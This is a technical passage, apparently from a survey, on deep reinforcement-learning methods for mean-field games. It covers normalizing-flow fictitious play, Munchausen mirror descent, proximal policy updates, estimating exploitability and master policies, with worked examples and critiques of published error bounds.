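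One workaround is to spread each simulated person out into a small bell curve and add up the curves, but this changes the game being solved. Suppose the crowd stands evenly on an interval of width 0.1, where its density is 10. Bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1 give a density of only about 3.8 in the middle, so the penalty for joining the crowd is much too low. Narrower curves reduce this bias but need more people, especially in higher dimensions. If 1,000 people spread evenly over a unit space divided into cells of side 0.1, each cell contains 100 people in one dimension, ten in two dimensions and one in three.

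A normalising flow gives the density directly. It transforms noise $z$ with a known density $p_0$ into a position $x = f(z,t)$, where $t$ is the time step and $f$ is invertible in $z$. The density at $x$ is then

$$p(x|t) = p_0\big(f^{-1}(x,t)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(x,t)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant accounts for how $f$ stretches or squeezes the noise. For example, $f(z) = z/2$ squeezes uniform noise on $[0,1]$ into $[0, 0.5]$, which doubles its density. Training adjusts $f$ so that simulated positions have a high density under the formula.

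DEDA-FP trains three networks in each round: a best response, an average policy, and a normalizing flow. The average policy learns from a buffer as before, and the flow learns from agents that follow the average policy. The next best response is then trained against a population sampled from the flow. The flow has its own bias, because it transforms Gaussian noise invertibly and so gives every point some density, including points inside walls.

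The average-policy network is also limited by its output, which is the mean and standard deviation of a single Gaussian distribution over actions for each time and position. Suppose that, at some position, half of the moves in the buffer are 0.3 to the left and half are 0.3 to the right. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, so about 26% of its moves are shorter than 0.1, although no past policy made such a move. With finitely many actions, a softmax can give each direction probability one half. With continuous actions, the network would need to return a distribution with several peaks.

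### The DEDA-FP experiments

Magnino and colleagues compare DEDA-FP with two simpler versions of it. One stores all past policies, much like the flocking method, and the other learns an average policy but has no normalizing flow. Both represent the population with simulated agents and use Gaussians when the reward depends on a density. They ran each method four times independently on each game.

In the beach-bar game, people move along the interval $[0,1]$ for ten steps. They want to be near a bar at 0.5 but are penalized for moving and for the density around them. DEDA-FP produced a smoother crowd around the bar than the simpler versions did, and its estimated exploitability was no worse. A smoother crowd is plausible because the random movement in this game is also smooth, but there was no exact solution to compare it with. The bell curves also give the simpler versions a slightly different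 reward, so equal exploitability does not guarantee equal accuracy in the original game.

In the linear-quadratic game, players on $[-1,1]$ want to be near 0.6 and near the crowd's average position. The estimated exploitability was close to zero after a few rounds and stayed there. The crowd gathered near 0.6, and the learned action was roughly linear in position, as expected from theory for games of this type. The policy was erratic at late time steps far from the target, where few players remained to provide training examples.

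The convergence theorems for monotone games do not cover this game, because players like to be near the average and the average also affects how they move. However, the reward weights the target five times as heavily as the crowd, so the game may still be easy. The game also depends on the crowd only through its average position, so it cannot show any benefit from knowing the density.

The four-room game is the best test of the flow. People start in a small square in one corner of a two-dimensional space with walls and have 20 steps to spread out. Their reward contains $-\log(\mu(x)+\epsilon)$, with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid the logarithm of zero. They spread through all four rooms, and the final exploitability is comparable for all three methods.

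The clearest difference was in sampling speed, with DEDA-FP generating 5,000 samples of the crowd over 20 time steps more than ten times faster than the simpler versions. Those versions simulate people step by step, with a policy decision and a check for walls at each step, whereas the flow can produce positions for any time step directly. The flow learns the distribution at each time separately, so it gives snapshots of the crowd rather than the paths of individuals, but snapshots are enough to compute the reward. The comparison covers only sampling, and training the flow takes additional time.

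### What the error bound implies

Magnino and colleagues also prove a bound on how errors in the three networks affect exploitability. Let $b_i$ be the reward that the learned best response gives up in round $i$, $s_i$ the error of the average-policy network, and $f_i$ the error of the flow. The two steps of their proof combine to

$$\mathcal{E}(\bar\pi^k) \le \frac{e_1}{k} + 4Lf_k + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\Big[(i+1)\,b_{i+1} + C_1\,(s_{i+1}+f_{i+1}) + \frac{C_2}{i}\Big],$$

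where $e_1$ is the exploitability after the first round, measured against the learned crowd, and $L$ limits how sharply rewards react to the crowd. The printed theorem has a constant in place of the first two terms, which makes no difference to the argument below.

The sum averages imitation and flow errors, so constant errors make a constant contribution. Best-response errors are multiplied by $i+1$, so if every best response falls short by $b$, their contribution after $k$ rounds is about $bk/2$, which grows without limit. The table gives this contribution for several ways training might improve.

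| Best-response error in round $i$ | Contribution after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1$ | 5.05 | 50.0 |
| $0.1/\sqrt{i}$ | 0.67 | 2.11 |
| $0.1/i$ | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| $0.1/i^2$ | 0.0042 | 0.00065 |

The bound vanishes only if best-response errors shrink faster than $1/i$, so training must become steadily more accurate. Soft actor-critic makes this harder because its bonus for random actions makes behaviour slightly suboptimal even after perfect training, unless the bonus fades. Magnino and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee of convergence to an approximate equilibrium, but it provides no long-run guarantee if the training error stays constant.

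The growth comes from the proof and need not happen in practice. The proof tracks how much the *learned* response gains over the average policy. A good response can follow a poor one, so this gain can jump by $b_i$ from one round to the next. The proof multiplies the gain by $i$, so it adds about $i\,b_i$ in every round, as if the gain jumped each time. But the gain can't keep jumping up unless it also drops in between.

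For monotone games with fixed transitions, we can avoid the factor by tracking the exact exploitability, as in the earlier continuous-time argument for imperfect best responses. If the averaging is exact and rewards are Lipschitz continuous, that argument also works in discrete rounds, with an extra term of order $\ln k/k$. Constant errors then leave constant exploitability, which fits the linear-quadratic test better than unlimited growth does.

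The theorem also needs a stronger assumption, something like monotonicity. It assumes only that rewards and flows vary at a bounded rate, and an appendix adds that the equilibrium should be unique. If all errors were zero, the bound would fall like $\ln k/k$ in every game that meets these conditions. But exact fictitious play cycles forever in Shapley's 1964 game, which has a unique equilibrium, and a crowd version in which half the people take each player's role meets all the conditions. Magnino and colleagues mention monotonicity only as a way to ensure uniqueness.

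A smaller problem is that $s_i$ compares the average-policy network with the plain average of past policies, while a network trained on the buffer approaches the average weighted by visits. Taken literally, the definition therefore gives even a perfectly trained network a positive error.

### Measuring exploitability with a trained deviator

In games like these, the usual estimate of exploitability is the gain of a trained deviating policy $\tilde\pi$:

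$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(\pi) = J(\tilde\pi;\mu^\pi) - J(\pi;\mu^\pi) = \mathcal{E}(\pi) - \Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';\mu^\pi) - J(\tilde\pi;\mu^\pi)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is the deviator's training error, which is never negative, so the estimate is at most the true value. In the two-bar game with an even split, the true exploitability is 0.2. A deviator who has learned to choose bar A three times out of four gains only 0.1. One who has learned to choose bar B loses 0.2, so the estimate would be negative.

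A low estimate can therefore mean either that the policy is close to equilibrium or that the deviator is weak. These are especially hard to tell apart when the same method trains the policy and the deviator. For example, if soft actor-critic cannot find a shortcut between two obstacles, neither the crowd nor the deviator will take it.

In the flocking experiments, Perrin and colleagues estimate exploitability by using the newest best response as the deviator and comparing its reward with the average reward of the older ones against the same crowd. In one six-dimensional test, the best responses kept improving until round 40, and the estimated exploitability had a bump before then. A rise in the estimate may therefore reflect a better deviator rather than a worse policy. To smooth the curve, they use the best of the last five policies as the deviator and then apply a moving average over ten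 points. Choosing the best of several deviators also brings the estimate closer to the true maximum.

Other errors can push the estimate in either direction. With few test runs, a deviator may score well by luck, and choosing the highest-scoring of several inflates the estimate. The learned flow may also differ from the true crowd. Magnino and colleagues prove that replacing the true crowd with the learned flow changes the exact exploitability by at most $4Lf_k$; the change can be an increase or a decrease. They acknowledge that their evaluation depends on how well they approximate the environment.

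### Learned and exact best responses

In a small game, one can avoid these problems by computing the exploitability from the model, even if the players learn from samples. In Bench-MFG, Magnino and colleagues do this for the beach with one bar, which has seven cells and three actions. They run fictitious play with best responses that are either exact or learned by deep Q-learning or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy network directly in small steps. DEDA-FP also uses PPO, in the four-room game.

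All three versions reached similar final exploitability, but they differed in how exploitability changed along the way and in how much their results varied. The similar final values suggest that averaging can work despite moderate errors in the best responses. However, the comparison covers only one monotone game, and Magnino and colleagues call it preliminary. The game has only 21 combinations of cell and action, so a learner can try each one many times. The test therefore hardly involves the hard part of a large game, which is finding good actions in states that the learner rarely or never visits.

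The same comparison is possible in much larger games, such as the evacuation of the 20-storey building, where a learner would have to find its way from one staircase to the next.

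## Mirror descent with neural networks

Mirror descent does not average policies, but it does sum the Q-functions from all rounds, and with neural networks each round's Q-function is a separate network. Adding up the networks' weights fails for the same reason as averaging them. Adding up their outputs gives the right totals, but after 500 rounds the program has to store 500 networks and evaluate all of them whenever a player chooses an action. One could train another network to learn the sum, but its errors would add to those in the Q-functions.

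Laurière and colleagues avoid the addition with deep Munchausen online mirror descent, which in each round trains one network that already contains the sum of all earlier rounds. They adapted it from a single-agent method that Nino Vieillard, Olivier Pietquin and Matthieu Geist published in 2020. The learner adds the logarithm of its own policy to its reward, which is why the method is named after Baron Munchausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

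### How one network can contain the sum

Let $\tau = 1/\alpha$ be the inverse of the earlier step size, so that a large $\tau$ means small steps. One round of mirror descent multiplies each probability by $\exp(Q^k/\tau)$ and rescales. Leaving out the time index for now, this is

$$\pi^{k+1}(a|x) = \frac{\pi^k(a|x)\,\exp\big(Q^k(x,a)/\tau\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The same policy also solves an optimisation problem that involves only the latest Q-function and the previous policy:

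$$\pi^{k+1}(\cdot|x) = \arg\max_p\Big[\sum_a p(a)\,Q^k(x,a) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi^k(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi^k) = \sum_a p(a)\log\big(p(a)/\pi^k(a|x)\big)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which charges the new policy for moving away from the old one. To check the claim, take logarithms in the update rule, which gives $Q^k = \tau\log\pi^{k+1} - \tau\log\pi^k + \tau\log Z$. Substituting this for $Q^k$ turns the square bracket into

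$$\tau\log Z(x) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi^{k+1}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $p = \pi^{k+1}$. So mirror descent needs no information about earlier rounds beyond the previous policy.

Now write out the divergence in the optimisation problem and collect the terms that are linear in $p$:

$$\sum_a p(a)\Big[Q^k(x,a) + \tau\log\pi^k(a|x)\Big] - \tau\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

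Because the last term is the entropy, the next policy is a softmax instead of a greedy policy. It is the softmax of $\tilde Q^k/\tau$, where $\tilde Q^k(x,a)$ is the bracket.

A network that learns $\tilde Q^k$ contains the whole sum. Since $\pi^k$ is itself the softmax of the running totals $y^k$, $\tau\log\pi^k(a|x)$ equals $\tau y^k(x,a)$ minus a number that is the same for every action. Adding $Q^k$ turns $\tau y^k$ into $\tau y^{k+1}$, so

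$$\tilde Q^k(x,a) = \tau\,y^{k+1}(x,a) - c^k(x),$$

and the softmax cancels $c^k(x)$.

In the two-bar game with $\tau = 1$, the second round starts with 59.9% of the crowd at bar A. The reward is 0.401 at bar A and 0.199 at bar B. Adding the logarithm of each bar's share of the crowd to its reward gives $-0.112$ for A and $-0.714$ for B. The difference, 0.603, equals A's lead in the running totals after two rounds, so applying the softmax puts 64.6% of the crowd at A, as before.

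### The modified Bellman equation and the training loop

It would be possible to learn $Q^k$ with one network and then add $\tau\log\pi^k$, but the next round would need the logarithm of the resulting policy, which again depends on every past network. The network therefore has to learn $\tilde Q^k$ directly. Substituting $Q^k = \tilde Q^k - \tau\log\pi^k$ into the backward equation gives

$$\tilde Q^k_n(x,a) = r(x,a,\mu^k_n) + \tau\log\pi^k_n(a|x) + \sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a,\mu^k_n)\sum_{a'}\pi^k_{n+1}(a'|x')\Big[\tilde Q^k_{n+1}(x',a') - \tau\log\pi^k_{n+1}(a'|x')\Big],$$

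with only the first two terms at the final step. The first logarithm lowers the reward for actions that the previous policy rarely chose. The second removes the same adjustment from the value of the next state. Without it, the adjustments at later steps would leak into the values of earlier actions.

Laurière and colleagues conclude that the Munchausen form produces the same policy as ordinary mirror descent in every round. As long as all computation is exact, it therefore leaves the equilibrium unbiased, and the convergence proofs for mirror descent apply to it. The divergence term disappears once the policy stops changing, unlike a penalty with a fixed reference policy.

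The neural version repeats four steps, with time as an input to the network:

1. Compute the flow $\mu^k$ of the current policy $\pi^k$ with the forward equation.
2. Let a player act against this flow. She usually takes the action that the network in training values most and sometimes a random one. Store each transition, consisting of the time $n$, state $x$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $x'$.
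3. Train the network $\tilde Q_\theta$ on random batches of transitions to reduce the average of $\big(\tilde Q_\theta(n,x,a) - T\big)^2$, where the target is

$$T = r + \tau\log\pi^k_n(a|x) + \sum_{a'}\pi^k_{n+1}(a'|x')\Big[\tilde Q_{\theta'}(n+1,x',a') - \tau\log\pi^k_{n+1}(a'|x')\Big].$$

4. Take the softmax of $\tilde Q_\theta/\tau$ as the next policy.

As in deep Q-learning, $\theta'$ is an older copy of the weights. The two changes from deep Q-learning are the logarithms and the average over next actions, which replaces a maximum. (The formula for $T$ in the main text of the 2022 paper has the opposite sign. The loss in its appendix agrees with the derivation.)

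The program needs only the network in training, its older copy and the network that defines the previous policy, so memory does not grow with the number of rounds. Neural fictitious play, by contrast, has to keep a growing buffer of past actions.

Training errors accumulate, however. If the network's estimate of $\tilde Q^k$ is off by $e^k$, that error enters the next policy as if it were part of the payoff, and it stays in the running total. Random errors partly cancel over many rounds, but systematic errors do not. If the network always overestimates bar A's payoff by 0.1, the crowd settles at $p = 0.75$ instead of 0.7, with an exploitability of 0.075.

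### Why bad actions cause trouble

If an action earns 1 less than the best action in every round, its logarithmic term $\tau\log\pi^k$ falls by about 1 per round, whatever the value of $\tau$, and reaches $-1{,}000$ after 1,000 rounds. With $\tau = 1$, the action's probability drops below the smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic after about 104 rounds. The computer rounds it to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

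A program can avoid this by computing the logarithm directly from the scores, but the network still has to output $-1{,}000$ for one action and accurately represent differences between others that may be as small as 0.01. Laurière and colleagues found that even with tables, rounding errors in very large numbers caused instabilities close to equilibrium.

Their remedy is to multiply the first logarithm by a factor $\omega$ between 0 and 1, leaving the second unchanged. The update becomes

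$$\pi^{k+1}(a|x) \propto \pi^k(a|x)^{\omega}\,\exp\big(q^k(x,a)/\tau\big),$$

where $q^k$ is a slightly altered Q-function. A Q-function from $j$ rounds ago now has weight $\omega^j$, so the method gradually forgets. With $\omega = 0.99$, the term for the bad action levels off near $-100$.

The price is a change in the game. Suppose each player receives a bonus of $-(1-\omega)\tau\log\pi_n(a|x)$ for the action she takes, which rewards randomising, and let $q^k$ be the Q-function including future bonuses. If mirror descent on this game uses a step size of $1/(\omega\tau)$, it chooses the $p$ that maximises

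$$\sum_a p(a)\,q^k(x,a) - \omega\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi^k\big) - (1-\omega)\tau\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

The two entropy terms add up to $-\tau\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, and what remains is linear in $p$ with coefficients $q^k + \omega\tau\log\pi^k$. The solution is the update above. This is the regularised mirror descent that Isobe and colleagues later studied, with a uniform reference policy and a penalty of $\lambda = (1-\omega)\tau$. Their exponential convergence result therefore covers the exact version in monotone games if the steps are small enough, and the earlier bound on the bias also applies:

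$$\mathcal{E} \le (1-\omega)\,\tau\,(T+1)\log|A|,$$

with $T$ again the final time step.

In a game with 101 time steps and five actions, $\tau = 10$ and $\omega = 0.99$ give $\lambda = 0.1$ and a bound of about 16. So even a factor close to one can matter in a long game when $\tau$ is large.

Later work limits the logarithm instead. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2024) cuts it off at a fixed lower limit. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (Wu, Lauriere and colleagues, 2025) replaces the factor with a threshold of $10^{-6}$. If the threshold applies to the probability inside the logarithm, a bad action keeps a probability of at most about one in a million, which distorts the policy much less than the bonus for randomising does.

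A limit also helps an action recover when the crowd changes. If an action has been worse by 1 for 1,000 rounds, it normally has to be better by 1 for about 1,000 rounds to catch up. With a probability floor of $10^{-6}$ and $\tau = 1$, it catches up in about 14 rounds.

### Five test games

Laurière and colleagues compared neural mirror descent with neural fictitious play on five games. The table's last column shows whether the continuous-time convergence theorem for exact mirror descent covers each game.

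| Game | States | Time steps | States × time steps | Covered by the theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 2 | 50 | 100 | no |
| Linear-quadratic | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | no |
| Four rooms | 10 × 10 | 40 | 4,000 | yes |
| Maze | 20 × 20 | 100 | 40,000 | not guaranteed |
| Three-population chase | 3 × (5 × 5) | 10 | 750 | yes |

In the epidemic game, people who go out catch the disease with probability 0.81 times the infected share. Keeping one's distance prevents infection but carries half the per-step penalty of being ill. Even though the game has only two states, the proof does not apply because the crowd affects the transitions.

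In the linear-quadratic game, players on a line want to be near the crowd's average position $m$ and are penalized for moving. The penalty for being away from the average is $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(m-x)^2$, and its monotonicity sum for two crowds is $+\kappa(m-m')^2$, which has the sign of a herding game.

The other three games contain the logarithmic crowd penalty that suits mirror descent. In the four rooms, this penalty is the whole reward, and people spread out. In the maze, people also want to reach a target, and the penalty for moving is larger in crowded cells, which the simplest form of monotonicity excludes. The chase is a smaller version of the chasing game of Perolat and colleagues.

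The three baselines are neural versions of fixed-point iteration, policy iteration and the softmax method of Cui and Koeppl. Neural mirror descent had the lowest exploitability in all five games. In the epidemic, exploitability kept falling only with neural mirror descent and neural fictitious play. Neural fictitious play also beat the baselines in the linear-quadratic game, the four rooms and the chase.

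Laurière and colleagues present the comparison as curves and give few numbers. For the linear-quadratic game, they report that exact mirror descent reached an exploitability of $10^{-12}$. They used its solution as a benchmark, and the neural version's crowd moved closer to it during training. In the four rooms, they also tried a linear function instead of a network with hidden layers, but it could not represent the policy well.

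Each curve shows the best result a method achieved after a search over its settings. The curves show what the methods can do when someone can measure exploitability exactly and use it to choose settings, but they are weak evidence about a typical run. The search may also favour methods with more settings to tune, and mirror descent has $\tau$ and $\omega$ in addition to the usual network training settings.

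### Proximal policy updates

*Regularization of the policy updates for stabilizing Mean Field Games* (Algumaei, Solozabal and colleagues, 2023) compares the OpenSpiel implementations of neural mirror descent and neural fictitious play with its own method, mean-field proximal policy optimisation. Both of its games have a target in one corner, which makes the four-room game harder than the one above. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of exploitability over five runs.

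| Method | Four rooms | Time | Maze | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural mirror descent | 64.4 ± 24.8 | 3 h 48 min | 153.8 ± 93.1 | 7 h 35 min |
| Neural fictitious play | 127.4 ± 15.2 | 8 h 35 min | 929.5 ± 46.4 | 9 h 45 min |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 15.8 ± 2.0 | 34 min | 93.6 ± 38.1 | 5 h 36 min |

The order of the first two methods agrees with the 2022 results. But none of the three comes close to an equilibrium in the maze. Exploitability measures a player's total gain from deviating over the whole game. Averaged over 100 steps, this gain is about 1.5 per step for the mirror-descent policy and more than 9 for neural fictitious play.

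The method of Algumaei and colleagues builds on PPO. For each action a player takes, PPO estimates the advantage $\hat A$, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. It then raises or lowers the action's probability accordingly, but only up to a point. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

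where the clip replaces a ratio outside the interval by its nearest end. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%.

In a mean-field game this is not enough, because many small updates against the same crowd add up to a best response, and the crowd then jumps as it does in fixed-point iteration. Algumaei and colleagues therefore use the formula twice, first to compare the policy with its version before the latest update, and then to compare it with the policy that generated the current crowd. They maximise $w$ times the first term plus $1-w$ times the second. The interval in the second term is much narrower, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ in the four rooms and 0.05 in the maze.

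Like the divergence in mirror descent, the second copy discourages the policy from moving far in one round and does not shift the equilibrium, where no action has a positive advantage. But it only weakens the incentive to move further, because the first copy still rewards doing so. Algumaei and colleagues give no convergence proof.

In their maze tests, the method did not converge with $w = 0$. Larger values sped up learning but caused oscillations, because in a single round the learner found a policy far better than the crowd's, and exploitability rose until the crowd's policy caught up. Widening the second interval to 0.2 made the results vary more, and narrowing it to 0.001 made progress smooth but slow.

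Algumaei and colleagues' method clearly outperforms mirror descent in the four rooms. In the maze, the difference of 60 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so five runs are too few to tell which method is better. Algumaei and colleagues also chose separate settings for their own method in each game, so part of its lead may come from tuning.

A related method, trust region policy optimization, has more theory. Ocello, Tiapkin and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games*, study it in stationary games with finitely many states and a bonus for randomising. The method improves the policy in steps of limited size and updates the population along the way. They prove that, with high probability, it reaches an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ in the game with the bonus after $1/\varepsilon^6$ interactions with the environment,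 up to constants and logarithms. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies this bound by about 64.

The main assumption of Ocello and colleagues concerns how the population reacts to a change in itself. Let $\Gamma_M(\mu)$ be the distribution after $M$ steps when everyone starts from $\mu$ and plays the best response to it, including the bonus. For some $M$ and some $C < 1$, any two distributions must satisfy

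$$\big\langle \mu-\mu',\ \Gamma_M(\mu)-\Gamma_M(\mu')\big\rangle \le C\,\|\mu-\mu'\|^2.$$

This condition is weaker than contraction, because it limits the reaction only in the direction of the original change. The analogous condition holds in the two-bar game at any temperature, because more people at bar A make bar B more attractive, so the left-hand side is negative however strong the reaction is. In the herding game, it holds only above a temperature of 0.5.

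Ocello and colleagues also assume that the population converges at a uniform rate under the best-response policies, and that the learner can restart from a distribution that covers every state those policies visit. Their theorem accounts for sampling errors but not for errors from neural networks.

### Later versions and what they changed

Brunnbauer, Lemmel and colleagues wrote their own implementation of neural mirror descent for *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024). They ran it ten times on the four-rooms game with a target and ten times without, for 100 rounds of learning per run. Exploitability fell quickly in the version without a target, where agents only had to spread out. This supports the 2022 result for one of its five games.

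Brunnbauer and colleagues mainly studied learning from recorded data, for cases such as traffic where experiments on people are impractical. The learner cannot observe the crowd that a new policy would create, so the method estimates it by reweighting the records. If half of the recorded people at a junction turned left and half turned right, and the new policy would send 90% left, each recorded left turn counts 1.8 times and each right turn 0.2 times. A second weight corrects for how many people the new policy brings to the junction.

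The training data consisted of 100,000 recorded episodes of 40 steps each. With data from a trained or half-trained policy, the results approached those of ordinary neural mirror descent. With data from random movement, the crowd failed to fill the farthest room, which few of the recorded agents had reached. The results depended more on how many state–action pairs the data covered than on how well the recorded agents had performed.

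The learner also needed an extra penalty on high values for actions missing from the data. Without it, exploitability oscillated and in some cases diverged. The method requires a known reward function and transitions that do not depend on the crowd, which rules out the epidemic game.

Wu and colleagues also implemented the 2022 algorithm as a baseline for policies that take the population as an input. When the population always started from the same distribution, all the methods they compared did well, including neural fictitious play. They still report convergence problems with the original algorithm, which they attribute to using the old policy both to collect data and to compute the target. Besides the threshold, they empty the replay buffer at the start of every round and take the probabilities in the target from the network being trained.

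The change to the target stabilises training, but it also alters the update. With exact computation, subtracting $\tau\log\pi^k$ from the solution now gives the Q-function of the new policy against the old crowd, whereas mirror descent uses the Q-function of the old policy. The two Q-functions agree when players make a single decision, as in the two-bar game, but not in longer games. The new update is partway between mirror descent and the proximal-point step, which uses both the new policy and the new crowd. The proof that the Munchausen form equals mirror descent therefore does not cover this version.

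Benjamin and Abate use no central learner. Each member of a finite population trains her own network during one continuous run, then shares her policy and an estimate of its return with her neighbours, who tend to adopt the policies with higher returns. In games where players gain from acting alike, these populations learned faster than independent learners and often faster than a single central learner. Benjamin and Abate explain that errors in the networks make some updates better than others, and communication spreads the better ones. A follow-up, *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025), extends the Munchausen form to populations that maximise average reward instead of seeking an equilibrium.

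Magnino and colleagues test learned best responses only within fictitious play, so their benchmark does not show how neural mirror descent performs on the random games where exact mirror descent did badly.

### What "scalable" means

The maze, the largest of the five games, has 40,000 combinations of position and time. Perolat and colleagues exactly solved a game set in a 20-storey building with 200,000 times as many combinations as the maze. Their moving-point game has nearly seven million times as many as the maze. Brunnbauer and colleagues used grids smaller than the maze, as did Wu and colleagues.

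Exact mirror descent handles large state spaces by going through a very long table. The neural version is useful because the number of weights need not grow with the number of states, and the learner does not need to know the transition probabilities. For the maze, the policy network of Algumaei and colleagues has about 13,800 weights, while a table of action probabilities has 200,000 entries.

Saving memory has no practical value at this size, because the table takes less than a megabyte. A computer that processes a billion state–action pairs per second would finish 1,000 rounds of exact mirror descent on the maze in under a second, compared with more than seven hours for the neural version. The neural method is only worth using in games where the exact method is impossible.

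Small games make it possible to compute exploitability exactly. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the work by Wu and colleagues, does this with dynamic programming.

Laurière and colleagues and Algumaei and colleagues compute the population flow exactly in every round of training, so each round has to go through every state, and the transition probabilities have to be available, at least to the simulator. For a game too large for this, the program would have to simulate a finite population or learn the distribution, as DEDA-FP does. Both add errors that are absent from these tests. Continuous actions need a further change because the softmax and the target both sum over all actions. Laurière and colleagues leave larger and continuous games to future work.

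Whether a network can replace a very long table also depends on the game. In the building, a network that receives the floor number and the position on the floor could learn one rule for finding the stairs and apply it on all 20 floors. In a randomly generated game, neighbouring states have nothing in common, so the network would have to memorise each one.

In *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games*, Wibault, Forkel and colleagues (2026) handle games with common noise by sampling only the shocks that affect everybody and computing the movements of individual players exactly. This requires known transition probabilities for individuals and few enough individual states to list. The method trains a policy network by gradient steps, not mirror descent, and converged about ten times faster than reinforcement learning that samples everything.

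In the moving-point game, one sampled noise history covers $1.2\times10^9$ combinations of position and time, which is less than 0.5% of the full table. A sixth random move would add only $2\times10^8$.

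## Policies that respond to the population

Most of the methods so far produce a policy for one known starting distribution, and that policy uses only a player's state and the time. It can perform badly if the population starts from a different distribution or if common noise makes the population evolve differently than expected.

Suppose half the crowd in the two-bar game starts in the street and the other half stays seated in one bar. If the seated half is at bar A, people in the street should go there with probability 0.4, which brings $p$ to the usual 0.7. If the seated half is at bar B, everyone in the street should go to bar A, which then pays 0.5, while bar B pays 0.1. A player who knows only that she is in the street can't tell these cases apart. The policy for either case has an exploitability of 0.3 in the other. The best compromise is to go to bar A with probability 0.7, which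 still has an exploitability of 0.105 in both cases.

*Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies* (Perrin, Laurière and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which people want to spread out along a line. Someone in the middle should move toward whichever side has fewer people.

Common noise causes the same difficulty even when everyone knows the starting distribution, because it makes the flow random. Instead of a separate table for every history of shocks, one can use a population-dependent policy $\tilde\pi(a|x,\mu)$, which takes the current distribution as an input. If past shocks have effects that the current distribution doesn't capture, the policy needs additional inputs. For example, the crowd looks the same just before and just after a bar closes, so the policy also needs an input for whether the bar is open.

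### Master policies

A master policy is a population-dependent policy that gives an equilibrium from every starting distribution. For a starting distribution $\mu_0$, the forward equation gives each later distribution $\mu_{n+1}$ from $\mu_n$, using $\tilde\pi(a|x,\mu_n)$ as the action probabilities. The name comes from the master equation, which Pierre-Louis Lions introduced to describe a player's value as a function of the population.

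Perrin and colleagues prove that a master policy exists if every starting distribution has exactly one equilibrium flow. They work with discounted games with no final step, so the policy doesn't need to depend on time. For each distribution $\mu$, let $\tilde\pi(\cdot|x,\mu)$ be the first step of an equilibrium policy that starts from $\mu$. Following this rule from $\mu_0$ leads to the next distribution on the equilibrium flow, $\mu_1$. The rest of that flow is also an equilibrium flow for a crowd that starts at $\mu_1$. Since it is the only one from $\mu_1$, the rule continues along it, and the same argument applies at every later step. Without uniqueness, the rule could start along one equilibrium and switch to another at the next step. In a herding game, for example, people might head towards bar A and then turn round.

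The learning problem becomes much larger because the network has to give sensible actions for every combination of state and distribution. On a grid of 256 cells, a distribution gives the share of the population in each cell. Even if every share were a multiple of 10%, there would be about $4\times10^{17}$ possible distributions. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so the network must generalise to the rest.

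### Fictitious play from many starting distributions

The method of Perrin and colleagues, master fictitious play, uses a finite training set $\mathcal{M}$ of starting distributions and keeps a separate average flow for each. Every round has three steps:

1. Train one population-dependent best response with deep Q-learning. It should maximise a player's reward averaged over all the starts in $\mathcal{M}$, against the average flow for each start.
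2. Simulate many players who use this policy to estimate its flow from each start.
3. Add each new flow to the average for its start.

Every round includes all the starts because a neural network trained on one task and then another tends to lose what it learned about the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

The network receives the distribution as a histogram, which lists the share of people in each cell. This worked in one dimension but not in two, probably because a flat list does not show which cells are neighbours. For two-dimensional games, Perrin and colleagues therefore treat the histogram as an image and pass it through a convolutional network, which processes nearby cells together. A second convolutional network processes a map of the player's own position, and a final network combines the two outputs.

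The algorithm returns all the best responses, and each player draws one at random, as in the flocking experiments. Because each policy now responds to the population, a policy from an earlier round may act differently in the final mixture than it did in that round, so the mixture is not guaranteed to reproduce the average flow.

Perrin and colleagues prove that exploitability falls like $1/t$ in continuous time for strictly monotone games with fixed transitions. Their proof applies the earlier argument for fictitious play to each start in $\mathcal{M}$ separately and assumes exact best responses. It does not cover neural networks or starts outside the training set.

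They tested the method on two games with a logarithmic crowd penalty. In the first, people spread out along a line of 32 cells. The training set consisted of four bell-shaped distributions with the same width and different centres. In the second, people on a 16 × 16 grid want to be near a bar in the middle, and the training distributions were again bell-shaped. The test sets contained two kinds of distribution:

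- bell-shaped ones of various widths, centred between the training ones;
- random ones, made by drawing a number between 0 and 1 for each cell and rescaling.

The comparison included exact equilibrium policies for single starts, a policy trained on rewards averaged over the starts, and the master policy's algorithm without the population input. On the grid, the master policy had lower exploitability than all of these, except when an exact policy was tested on the start it was computed for. The version without the population input failed even though it was trained on several starts, so such training is not enough on its own.

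The random distributions are an easy test on the line. No cell gets much more than twice the average share, so the crowd is already spread almost evenly, which is what the players want. Even a policy of moving at random did well on them. The bell-shaped test distributions are harder, but they lie between training examples of the same general shape.

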